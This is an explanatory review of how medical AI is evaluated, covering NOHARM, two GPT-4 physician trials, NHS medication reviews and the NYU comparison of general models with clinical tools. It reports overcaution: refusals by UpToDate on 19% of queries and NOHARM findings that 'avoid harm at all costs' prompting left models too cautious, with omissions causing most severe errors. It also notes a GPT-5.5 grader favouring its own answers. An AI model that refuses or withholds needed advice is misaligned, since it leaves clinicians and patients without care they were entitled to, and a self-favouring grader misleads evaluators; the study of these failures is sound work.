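The o1-preview model scored 58.2%, below both experienced doctors and the older, simpler GPT-4o. On Brodeur and colleagues' written cases, the same model had earned full marks on nearly every write-up and far outscored GPT-4 on management, so those results alone would have given little reason to expect this.

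The models were typically overconfident, choosing −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. In practice, a model could treat an irrelevant fact as reassuring. For example, if the man's pain eases after he takes an antacid, the chance of a heart attack barely changes, but a model that answers −2 might drop the diagnosis.

Part of the low score may come from how models use the scale. A model that answers +2 where most experts answer +1 has understood the fact but still loses marks. Answers are also compared with expert opinion rather than with patients' eventual outcomes, and this favours other experts. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the format "a deliberately constrained proxy" for the revision of beliefs and warns against treating it as a score for how a model handles uncertainty in free text.

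In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) checked a model's estimates against patient outcomes instead of relying on opinion. Using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, they asked the model at several points in each stay for the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they also gave the model its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46.2% of cases and shrank in 30.3%.

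Another experiment kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% increased the new one by 26 percentage points on average. A wrong early estimate can therefore still influence the model after the evidence has changed, and tests of a single answer cannot detect this risk.

Zeng and Zhang's results only partly agree with the script concordance findings. Their model overreacted in one direction, as strong evidence of deterioration raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. But neutral information did not change its estimates. Neutral facts in a table of breathing measurements are probably easier to recognise than a misleading detail in a patient's story. The study also used small open models, and the main one could hardly tell which patients would need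 a ventilator, so the study's figures are a poor guide to how the best current models behave.

### Two trials of physicians with GPT-4

Brodeur and colleagues took the physicians' scores for their management cases and unpublished diagnostic cases from two randomized trials led by Ethan Goh. Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical value. They are still useful here because they tested the same model on two different tasks, with physicians making the final decisions.

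In the diagnostic trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the latter. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit.

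GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a program that did better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The result led another team to build a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration and test it in a separate trial, *From Tool to Teammate*.

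The management trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, ran from November 2023 to April 2024 with 92 physicians and five cases. GPT-4 did raise the average score, from 35.7% to 43.0%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the estimated effect was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2, and that physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

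GPT-4 may have helped as much with diagnosis as with management. The two effects differ by 4.5 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −3 to 12, which includes zero. This interval is calculated from the trials' confidence intervals and treats the trials as independent.

Even a clear difference would not show that the task caused it, because the trials also had different physicians, cases and rubrics. The management rubric gives points for each additional item, so physicians who spent two more minutes on a case and copied several suggestions from GPT-4 would have gained points even if their judgment had not improved. A fair test would assign the same physicians to both tasks, with and without the model, and score the answers in comparable ways.

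The trials give good evidence that a model's own score doesn't predict how much it will help a physician. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the diagnostic cases and 42% on the management cases. From those scores, an evaluator would have expected it to help more with diagnosis, but the trials gave no sign of that. On management, physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, almost the same as the model's, so they seem to have gained most of the benefit it could provide. On diagnosis, physicians using GPT-4 still scored 16 points below the model.

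The higher management scores don't show that the physicians' plans were safer, either. Most of the rubric gave credit for good orders but subtracted nothing for harmful ones, as in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study does count harmful orders.

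## Treatment and management: the NOHARM study of harmful advice

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark for treatment advice. A primary care doctor describes a patient and asks what to do, and the model has to answer as a specialist would. Wu and colleagues published the first version in December 2025 and revised it heavily in July 2026, with newer models, a new main score and a randomized study of physicians. The results below come from the revision unless dated December 2025.

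According to ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the page through which developers submit their models, a model receives one case as plain text and returns a plan in free text. Several language models then grade the plan against a rubric. In the page's sample reply, the patient has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and the plan begins with an urgent referral to an allergist and a hold on the next dose.

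### From 16,399 consultations to 100 cases

The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In each case, a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient, and the specialist had read the chart and written back. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 consultations and removed the older ones and those without a specialist's reply, which left 4,356.

Three physicians then chose 149 candidates from ten of the specialties that doctors consulted most often: allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. They wanted varied topics and clinically significant questions with enough detail to answer them. Selecting by these criteria removed nearly 97% of the remaining consultations, so the final set is far from a random sample of what doctors ask. Vague and trivial questions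 mostly dropped out, which probably makes severe errors more common in the benchmark than in everyday consultations.

Specialists reviewed the 149 candidates, and any one of them could reject a case. Wu and colleagues also dropped some approved cases because they wanted exactly ten per specialty. The reviewers asked for small changes in 61% of cases, either to add a missing detail or to remove advice that reflected one hospital's habits. The cases are therefore tidier than the original messages, though much less tidy than exam questions.

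Finally, physicians selected slight changes to the wording and details of the 100 cases, which produced 1,000 variants. These test whether a model's advice stays the same when the question changes a little. They add no new patients, so Wu and colleagues treat the original case as the unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

A hundred patients is a small number for measuring rare errors. If a model made a severe error in three of 100 independent cases, its true error rate could plausibly be from under 1% to more than 8%. Results for a single specialty, which has only ten cases, are much less certain.

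### Rating 4,249 actions

Grading a plan fairly requires knowing what else the doctor could have done. To list these options, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case and collected 17,278. A physician, with help from two models, merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case, including tests, medicines, procedures, counselling and follow-up.

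Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. This produced 12,747 ratings on the 1–9 scale described in the first section. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a commission. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

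When the raters disagree about severity, the study uses the milder rating. An omission is severe only if all three raters gave the action a 9, so ratings of 9, 9 and 8 make it moderate. The counts of severe errors are conservative in this respect.

The NOHARM rubrics may still miss some dangerous advice. Specialists rated a list of actions that models had drafted, although ARISE Network describes the rubrics as written by specialists. Most of those models are now several generations old. If none of them proposed an action and no reviewer added it, omitting it carries no penalty. A new and bizarre recommendation would presumably match nothing on the list and also go unpenalized, much like the hundredfold overdose that the rubric missed in Farrow and colleagues' example.

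### Scoring an answer about a urinary infection

The main score in the July revision is a weighted F1, which combines two fractions. Recall is the share of the right actions that the plan includes, and falls with each omission. Precision is the share of the plan's actions that are right, and falls with each commission. Mild actions have a weight of 1, moderate ones 8 and severe ones 24. Without the refinements, such as a penalty for long answers, the calculation is roughly this:

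recall = (weight of right actions in the plan) / (weight of all right actions)

precision = (weight of right actions in the plan) / (weight of right and wrong actions in the plan)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a woman has an uncomplicated urinary infection, and a model answers, "Take nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days, with tramadol for the pain. Cranberry juice may help." Nitrofurantoin is a standard antibiotic for this infection, and tramadol is an opioid. The ratings in the table are invented.

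| Action on the list | Three ratings | In the answer? | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe nitrofurantoin for five days | 9, 9, 8 | Yes | Right | 8 |
| Explain when to come back | 8, 8, 8 | No | Moderate omission | 8 |
| Order a urine test | 8, 7, 7 | No | Mild omission | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2, 2, 2 | Yes | Moderate commission | 8 |
| Order a CT scan | 3, 3, 2 | No | No error | – |
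| Suggest cranberry juice | 5, 5, 6 | Yes | No penalty | – |

Recall is 8/17, or 0.47, because the answer includes only one of the three right actions. Precision is 8/16, or 0.50, because the opioid weighs as much as the antibiotic. The F1 score is 0.48. The answer contains no severe error, so it would not count towards the severe-error rate.

The model's score would rise to 0.64 if it dropped the tramadol, and to 0.78 if it kept the tramadol but explained when to come back. The two errors have the same weight, but under this simplified formula, adding a right action raises the score more than removing a wrong one, because it raises both recall and precision rather than precision alone. Longer answers did have better recall, which is why Wu and colleagues introduced the length penalty.

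The weights are also a matter of choice. In the December 2025 version they were 1, 5 and 25, so five moderate errors equalled one severe error. Now three moderate errors do. For a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic mistakes, the severe-error rate is more relevant than the F1 score.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues tested 47 models and based their main results on 28 recent ones. The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best model to 24.6% for the worst. (One version of the abstract gives the maximum as 22.6%.) For comparison, they scored a plan that reassured every patient and did nothing else, which resulted in a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any model.

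Doing nothing is a low bar, but its 37% failure rate shows roughly how many cases required action. A plan with no tests or treatment can hardly fail except by omission, so about 37% of the cases must contain a critical action, meaning one that all three raters scored 9. A model could make a severe omission only in those cases. The best model therefore missed a critical action in at most 8% of them (2.9/37). If four-fifths of the worst model's failures were omissions, it missed a critical action in about half of them.

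Across all models, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, which suggests that holding back does not necessarily make a model safer. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues tested this with two prompts. The prompts told models either to "avoid harm at all costs" and give no more than five recommendations unless necessary, or to maximise benefit and minimise harm. GPT-5, which already gave few recommendations, became safer when encouraged to give more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended things freely, became less safe. Models seem to be safest at an intermediate level of caution, and some widely used ones were too cautious.

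The scoring may exaggerate the share of omissions. A specialist who answers a colleague's question doesn't always write down the obvious, and may leave some steps for a later message. NOHARM allows only one reply, so anything missing from it counts as an omission. The primary care doctor might also have ordered the missing test anyway. These objections are persuasive for mild omissions, such as the urine test above, but weaker for severe ones, because three physicians had independently given the missing action the highest possible rating. An adviser ought to mention such an action even if it seems obvious.

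Scores fell on the reworded cases, and weaker models lost proportionally more. Two doctors who describe the same patient slightly differently may therefore get plans of different quality. The Oxford study found similar inconsistency when members of the public described their symptoms.

A second model can catch some errors. Wu and colleagues had models review their own plans, revise another model's plan, or combine several independent plans into one. Performance improved significantly only when a strong model produced the final plan. When the strongest model did so, the combination had a higher F1 score and fewer severe errors than the best single model. A hospital that added a cheap, weak model as a final safety check might therefore see no benefit.

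### Predicting safety from other benchmarks

General benchmarks only partly predict safety, so a separate test like NOHARM is still needed. In the December 2025 version, the correlation between models' safety scores and their scores on other benchmarks was between 0.61 and 0.64, which means each of those benchmarks accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety scores.

In the July revision, the median share was 62% for the F1 score and 53% for the severe-error rate. Both the scores and the models had changed, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that general benchmarks had become better guides. Among the better half of the models, the shares were only 20% and 9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are a poor guide to the clinical safety of frontier models.

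Part of that fall is a statistical effect. Correlations shrink when only the top-scoring models are included, because those models differ less from one another. If scores followed a bell curve and the relationship were equally strong throughout, keeping the top half would reduce 62% to about 37%, and 53% to about 29%. The actual figures are lower, so Wu and colleagues are probably right that the relationship weakens among the top models, but it weakens less than the raw figures suggest, and the evidence comes from few models.

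Either way, a hospital can use a general benchmark to rule out a weak model, but the benchmark is of little use for choosing between two leading models, which is the choice most buyers face.

### 101 physicians and the advice they left out

NOHARM's cases come from generalists who wanted a specialist's help, so Wu and colleagues also tested generalists on them. They recruited 101 fully trained physicians from academic and community practices across the US. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4 (the strongest model at the time), and two with any resources they chose, including that chat and commercial clinical tools. The order varied between physicians, and the 606 plans covered all 100 original cases.

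Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI. Some physicians who could use it did not, and the difference in scores was larger between plans written with AI and plans written without it. But only the comparison between arms is randomized. Physicians who opened the chat may have been more thorough to begin with or opened it for different cases, so the larger difference may overstate what AI contributed.

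Even with AI, physicians performed well below the best models working alone, as in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. To see why, Wu and colleagues compared 230 conversations, from 75 physicians, with the plans that followed. GPT-5.4 had often suggested an action rated 7 or higher that the physician then left out of the plan. The conversations averaged 1.8 exchanges, and longer ones did not lead to better plans.

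Wu and colleagues describe this as physicians "frequently ignoring essential advice". Some probably did overlook the advice in a long reply, or disagreed with it. But a plan typed for a study isn't a complete record of what a doctor would do. Many doctors would tell a patient when to come back without thinking to write it down, whereas a model can give advice only in writing. The errors fit this explanation, since counselling made up a larger share of the physicians' errors than of the models', and diagnostic tests a smaller share. The study can't distinguish advice that physicians forgot from advice they would have given but didn't write down, and only the first would harm a patient.

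When Wu and colleagues pooled the best human answers, the result matched the best single model. Choosing the best answers after grading overstates how well the physicians did, but the result does suggest that they had the knowledge as a group and that individuals left out different things. If so, a short checklist of the two or three most critical actions might help more than another long reply, though the study did not test this.

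### Treatment tasks outside the benchmark

Physicians often ask OpenEvidence about fields other than their own. NOHARM is well suited to evaluating answers to these requests because its cases are generalists' questions to specialists. Wu and colleagues describe the cases as low in urgency but "slightly perplexing", and warn that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward primary care visits.

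NOHARM would not have included the man with chest pain at any stage of his illness. His doctors had to act within minutes, but the benchmark's cases come from doctors who could wait for a written reply because they had already decided that the patient was not an emergency. After his stent, he would have needed daily decisions as his blood results changed, and NOHARM's cases do not continue to a second day. The benchmark also has no cases addressed to surgeons, psychiatrists, obstetricians or cancer specialists, although oncology is among the fields that use OpenEvidence most.

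NOHARM covers dosing only in passing. An action on the list can include a dose, such as nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day, but a wrong dose apparently counts as an error of commission only if that wrong dose is on the list. The study therefore can't show how often a model fails to adjust a blood thinner for impaired kidney function. Measuring that would require testing the same drug in many patients with different weights and kidney function.

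Another gap is that Wu and colleagues treat actions as largely independent, apart from rules for equivalent alternatives and for actions that make others unnecessary. They acknowledge that real decisions depend on each other in more complicated ways. For example, a plan for a man with angina and erectile dysfunction could be credited for both nitroglycerin and sildenafil, even though combining them is dangerous.

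The ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres, where a referral or scan is usually easy to arrange, and raters had to ignore cost. Many wasteful actions were rated in the middle of the scale, which carries no penalty, so a plan with several pointless but harmless tests can still score well apart from the penalty for length.

NOHARM measures potential harm, since nobody carried out the plans. A severe-error rate of 2.9% therefore does not mean that 2.9% of patients would be severely harmed. The share could be lower, because a doctor who read the plans would have rejected some of the bad advice and supplied some of what was missing. It could also be higher in a clinic where a hurried doctor follows whatever the model writes.

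### Medication reviews with NHS records

Much of treatment involves managing prescriptions that someone else started years ago. In a medication review, a pharmacist or doctor checks every medicine a patient takes and decides what to stop, start or change. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave this task to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model they could run inside the secure system holding the patient records.

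The patients came from Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Their records contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital episodes, but no written notes. Normand and colleagues deliberately included many difficult patients. Of the 300 they selected, 100 met a recognised indicator of hazardous prescribing. Another 100 met no indicator but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity. The last 100 also met no indicator, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients for poor data, leaving 277.

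An experienced clinician read each record alongside the model's output and judged the problems the model had identified and the changes it proposed. Past reviews in the records could not serve as the reference standard because doctors changed a patient's medicines within three months about equally often whether the review had recorded a problem (30.8%) or not (30.2%).

| Patients | Question | Number right |
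|---|---|---|
| 206 with a problem | Did the model flag the patient? | 206 |
| The same 206 | Did it identify all the problems and no false ones? | 121 |
| Those 121 | Was the proposed change fully appropriate? | 71 |
| 71 without a problem | Did it leave the patient alone? | 59 |

An evaluation that checked only whether a patient had any problem would have reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.1%. The full output was right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), of whom 71 had an appropriate change and 59 were correctly left alone. This is not an estimate for the whole population because of how Normand and colleagues chose the patients. The average score was higher for patients on fewer medicines, at 0.83 for those on up to four and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

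Even the 100% figure is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer before making a judgment and may have been swayed towards agreeing with it. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on the same records, its answers were often inconsistent, especially for patients it had not flagged at first, whom it flagged 37% of the time on later runs. They calculated from these figures that a model this inconsistent should have agreed with the clinician on about 87.8% of patients, but the clinician agreed with the answer shown on the screen for 95.7%.

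Normand and colleagues classified 178 failures by the model. Only 25 (14%) were factual, such as misidentifying Monomil XL, a brand of heart drug, as an opioid. The rest came from misapplying relevant knowledge. The model recommended restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. It advised a 76-year-old to stop amitriptyline at once, when the dose should be reduced gradually. It also treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate prescription and advised stopping one, although the patient's intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides.

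The prompt included a note that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and an instruction to consider whether the patient was near the end of life. The model still made mistakes on both points, so a warning in the prompt is evidently not a reliable safeguard.

Other mistakes may have come from the prompt. The model was told to recommend specific actions and not simply refer the patient to a specialist, yet the clinician marked it down for stopping specialists' drugs without consulting them. Normand and colleagues accept that their instruction to act decisively may have contributed to this overconfidence. In the only failure that the clinician classed as potentially severe, the model advised stopping verapamil, a heart drug, immediately and did not recognise that the patient needed it to control their heart rate. The prompt's example of a correct answer begins "Stop verapamil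 immediately". This may be a coincidence, but an evaluator would want to rerun that case without the example.

These errors differ in type from those in NOHARM. Among the 85 patients whose problems the model got only partly right, it reported at least one false problem in 57, and in the other 28 it only missed problems. Unneeded interventions were at least as concerning as omissions. The comparison is rough, since NOHARM's figure of more than 80% covers only severe errors and the NHS prompt encouraged the model to intervene. But if a hospital had responded to NOHARM by encouraging its model to recommend more, it would probably have made these medication reviews worse.

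The likely harm was also much smaller. The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. Normand and colleagues caution that changes to long-term medicines may offer fewer chances for catastrophe than emergency prescribing. There are usually weeks to notice that a patient has stopped a blood pressure tablet by mistake, whereas the man given nitroglycerin after sildenafil could be seriously harmed within minutes.

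The model's results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. It was small enough to run on the available computers, had no access to a drug database and could not ask for more information. A database lookup would probably have corrected the mistake about Monomil XL. It would have helped less with the frail woman's four heart drugs, because the guidelines recommend those drugs and the reason not to restart them was her particular circumstances.

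## General models and clinical tools: two comparisons with opposite results

A hospital that wants to give its doctors a language model can choose a general one, such as GPT or Claude, or a clinical retrieval tool, such as OpenEvidence. Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached opposite results about which kind performs better. A team at NYU Langone Health in New York reported in Nature Medicine on 12 June that general models did better than clinical tools on three tests. In July, Wu and colleagues' revision of NOHARM ranked four clinical retrieval tools above the best general models.

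### Three tests at NYU

The NYU team compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of the medical reference UpToDate. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The scores for real queries come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies.

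| System | MedQA (500 exam questions) | HealthBench (500 items) | Real queries (100, scored 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The MedQA gap is partly due to when the systems were tested. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested OpenEvidence on the exam questions in September 2025 and UpToDate in November. It compared them with older general models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91.4% was not significantly better than OpenEvidence's 89.6%. The published paper tested newer general models in February 2026 but reused the clinical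 tools' 2025 answers.

HealthBench, the second test, is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations in which the model must write the next reply. Most of the conversations are synthetic, according to *Medmarks* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Farrow and colleagues found that 86% of the criteria apply to only one conversation each, and the rest come from a set of 34 shared by many conversations.

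*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how the benchmark is scored. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides whether the reply meets it. A conversation's score is the total points earned divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average across conversations.

Suppose the man with chest pain asks whether he can go back to bed, and the rubric has four criteria: tells him to call an ambulance (+10), asks what medicines he has taken (+5), uses plain language (+3), and suggests waiting until morning (−8). A plainly worded reply that tells him to call an ambulance scores 13/18, or 0.72. If it adds that he could also see how he feels in the morning, it scores 5/18, or 0.28. If it instead adds that he should take a neighbour's nitroglycerin while he waits for the ambulance, it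 still scores 0.72, because no criterion covers nitroglycerin.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a 22.5% disagreement rate among the physicians who checked HealthBench's grading. The rate was higher on the two skills that matter most in triage, at 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for whether a reply asked for missing context.

The choice of grader also affects the scores. In the earlier version of the NYU paper, GPT-4.1 graded everything, and OpenEvidence scored 74.3% and UpToDate 75.2%. In the published version, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded by majority vote, and the scores fell to 62.6% and 61.3%. The clinical tools' answers were apparently the same, so the new grading lowered their scores by 12 to 14 points. The gap between the top GPT model and OpenEvidence hardly changed (23 points before, 25 after).

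### The 100 real queries

For the third test, the NYU team sampled 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The team also included Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, and it did about as well as the two clinical tools.

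The raters agreed poorly on individual answers, though their marks rarely differed by more than one point. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averages over many answers are more stable, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. If every refusal received the lowest mark, 1, on every scale, UpToDate's actual answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81, or about 3.68, which is higher than Gemini's overall score. If refusals averaged 2, perhaps because raters considered them fairly safe, the figure is 3.44. UpToDate's low score may therefore be due more to its refusals than to the quality of its answers.

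OpenEvidence had a different weakness, averaging only 2.84 for clarity. The NYU team concluded that its problem was communication rather than knowledge, but clarity explains only part of its lower overall score. If the overall score is a plain average of the four scales, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall scores of 3.52 to 3.62. Twelve of the raters' optional notes on poor answers described a safety-critical omission by OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general model.

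The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts, but 100 queries are too few to show that they are equally safe. A system that gives one dangerous answer per 50 queries would give about two dangerous answers in this test, and a system that gives one per 200 would probably give none or one.

### Objections from reviewers and companies

The first draft sent to the journal's two reviewers used only two benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and that an OpenAI model had come first. The reviewer also noted that the paper did not analyse harm, and that the general models may have been trained on the questions because both benchmarks are public (data contamination).

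The NYU team responded by adding the 100 queries and the panel of three graders. It also dropped a statistical comparison between the two types of system, which was based on two clinical tools and three general models. After a second round of review, the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

The reviewer also asked the team to match the length and format of the answers. The team declined, arguing that layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is a good argument when a hospital is choosing between products, but a weaker one when the question is which product gives better medical advice.

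OpenEvidence responded much more harshly, publicly accusing the team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asking the journal for a retraction and an apology, as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. It said that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests. The earlier version of the paper lists consulting for Google, which makes Gemini, among Oermann's interests.

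The company's scientific objection was contamination, which is a serious problem for MedQA and HealthBench but can't explain the results on the 100 queries, because those had never been public. UpToDate instead criticised the "limited, non-reproducible sample" and the lack of a rigorous reference standard. The NYU team had published its rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody else can repeat the test.

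Publishing the queries would answer UpToDate's objection, but future models could then be trained on them. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues released 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept 70% private. When they deliberately trained a model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones, which gave them a way to detect such training. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern.

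### What could explain the reversal

A third comparison helps narrow down the explanations. Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. OpenEvidence did better than three general models, both on questions from its own users and on 187 questions from HealthBench.

| | NYU team | Wu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an exam question, a health conversation or a clinician's query | Write a full management plan | Answer a clinician's query or a HealthBench question |
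| Scoring | Answer key; rubric with three AI graders; physicians' marks from 1 to 4 | List of good and bad actions, weighted by severity, with AI graders | Specialists choose the better of two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best open-weight model | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | Four whose makers allowed automated testing | OpenEvidence |
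| Access to clinical tools | By hand, through a browser | Automated | Automated |
| Date of clinical tools' answers | September to November 2025; February 2026 for the 100 queries | May to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Ahead | General models | Clinical tools | OpenEvidence |

Prompts probably don't explain the reversal, because the clinical tools led under every prompt Wu and colleagues used. When the systems were told to make complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools' makers had already given them similar instructions.

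AI graders don't fully explain the opposite results either, because the clinical tools still won in NOHARM, which AI also graded. Feng and colleagues also had three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, although their rankings of the losing systems differed considerably and GPT-5.5 showed a strong bias toward its own answers.

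The task is a more plausible cause. NOHARM gives credit for each appropriate action but none for clarity, which was OpenEvidence's weak point at NYU. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the ranking of ten models changed with the task. They scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases.

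But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence for answering questions too. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the NOHARM study, also uses the tools in the opposite way to what the two rankings would suggest. He told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion.

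Feng and colleagues' result has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.8% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed responded. The source of the questions may also matter. NYU's questions came from GPT users, and most of Feng and colleagues' came from OpenEvidence users, so in both studies the winners included the product whose users had supplied the questions. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers for accuracy more often than its rival's, by 24.7 percentage points on questions from its own users and by 14.1 points on the HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence therefore led on both sets, though its lead on the first may have been larger because the questions came from its own users.

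Differences in how the tools were accessed and which versions were tested could explain much of the remaining gap. Wu and colleagues also entered some cases by hand, as the NYU team had done, and the clinical products did worse than in automated tests whenever both results were available. The two sets of tests were some weeks apart, so updates may have contributed. The hand-entered results may still be closer to what doctors get, because doctors also type into a browser. The four tools in NOHARM are also a selected group, since a company that expected a poor result could have refused automated access.

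To find the cause, researchers would have to test the same products on both tasks at the same time, with the same kind of access, and score every answer both ways. They could give the NYU queries and the NOHARM cases to OpenEvidence, UpToDate and the leading general models, then have physicians mark each answer from 1 to 4 and specialists rate the actions it recommends. The task would be the cause if the ranking changed between queries and cases under both scoring methods, and the scoring would be the cause if the ranking changed when the same answers were scored differently. If the clinical tools did better throughout, the NYU result probably came from older versions or browser access. Part of this work would not require running the models again, because physicians could mark the existing NOHARM plans from 1 to 4.

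### HealthBench Professional and the choice of hard cases

OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, replaces synthetic conversations with ones from clinicians. It covers medical research, writing and documentation, and consultations about care. OpenAI released it in 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for US health professionals.

According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations to 525 tasks through stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks come from red teaming, in which doctors deliberately try to make a model fail. The hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI says it selected for "quality, representativeness, and difficulty", in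 the words of Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, but selecting for difficulty makes a sample less representative.

Suppose 10% of the original conversations are hard, and a model scores 0.2 on those and 0.8 on the rest (all three numbers are invented). Its average is 0.74. In a benchmark where 35% of conversations are hard, the same model scores 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.59. The lower figure is useful for comparing good models, because they score similarly on easy questions, but it is a poor guide to how the model does in ordinary use.

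ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. According to OpenAI, physicians rated 99.6% of 6,924 test conversations before its launch safe and accurate, all but about 28. The HealthBench score is a share of rubric points on mostly difficult tasks, while the physicians' rating is a share of acceptable answers in clinicians' everyday work.

Selecting hard cases can also change how models rank. Two models might each fail on 20% of conversations, independently of each other. On a benchmark containing only conversations where the first model failed, the first would score zero and the second would succeed on about 80%. The red-teaming doctors were probably testing OpenAI's own models, and if so, the selection would have put those models at a disadvantage.

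The same reasoning applies to the comparison with physicians, who scored 43.7 with unlimited time and access to the web. The tasks were chosen because models found them hard, which should have favoured the physicians. As in NOHARM, the physicians' low score may partly reflect advice they didn't write down. The official score is adjusted for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, but the adjustment can't add points for missing advice.

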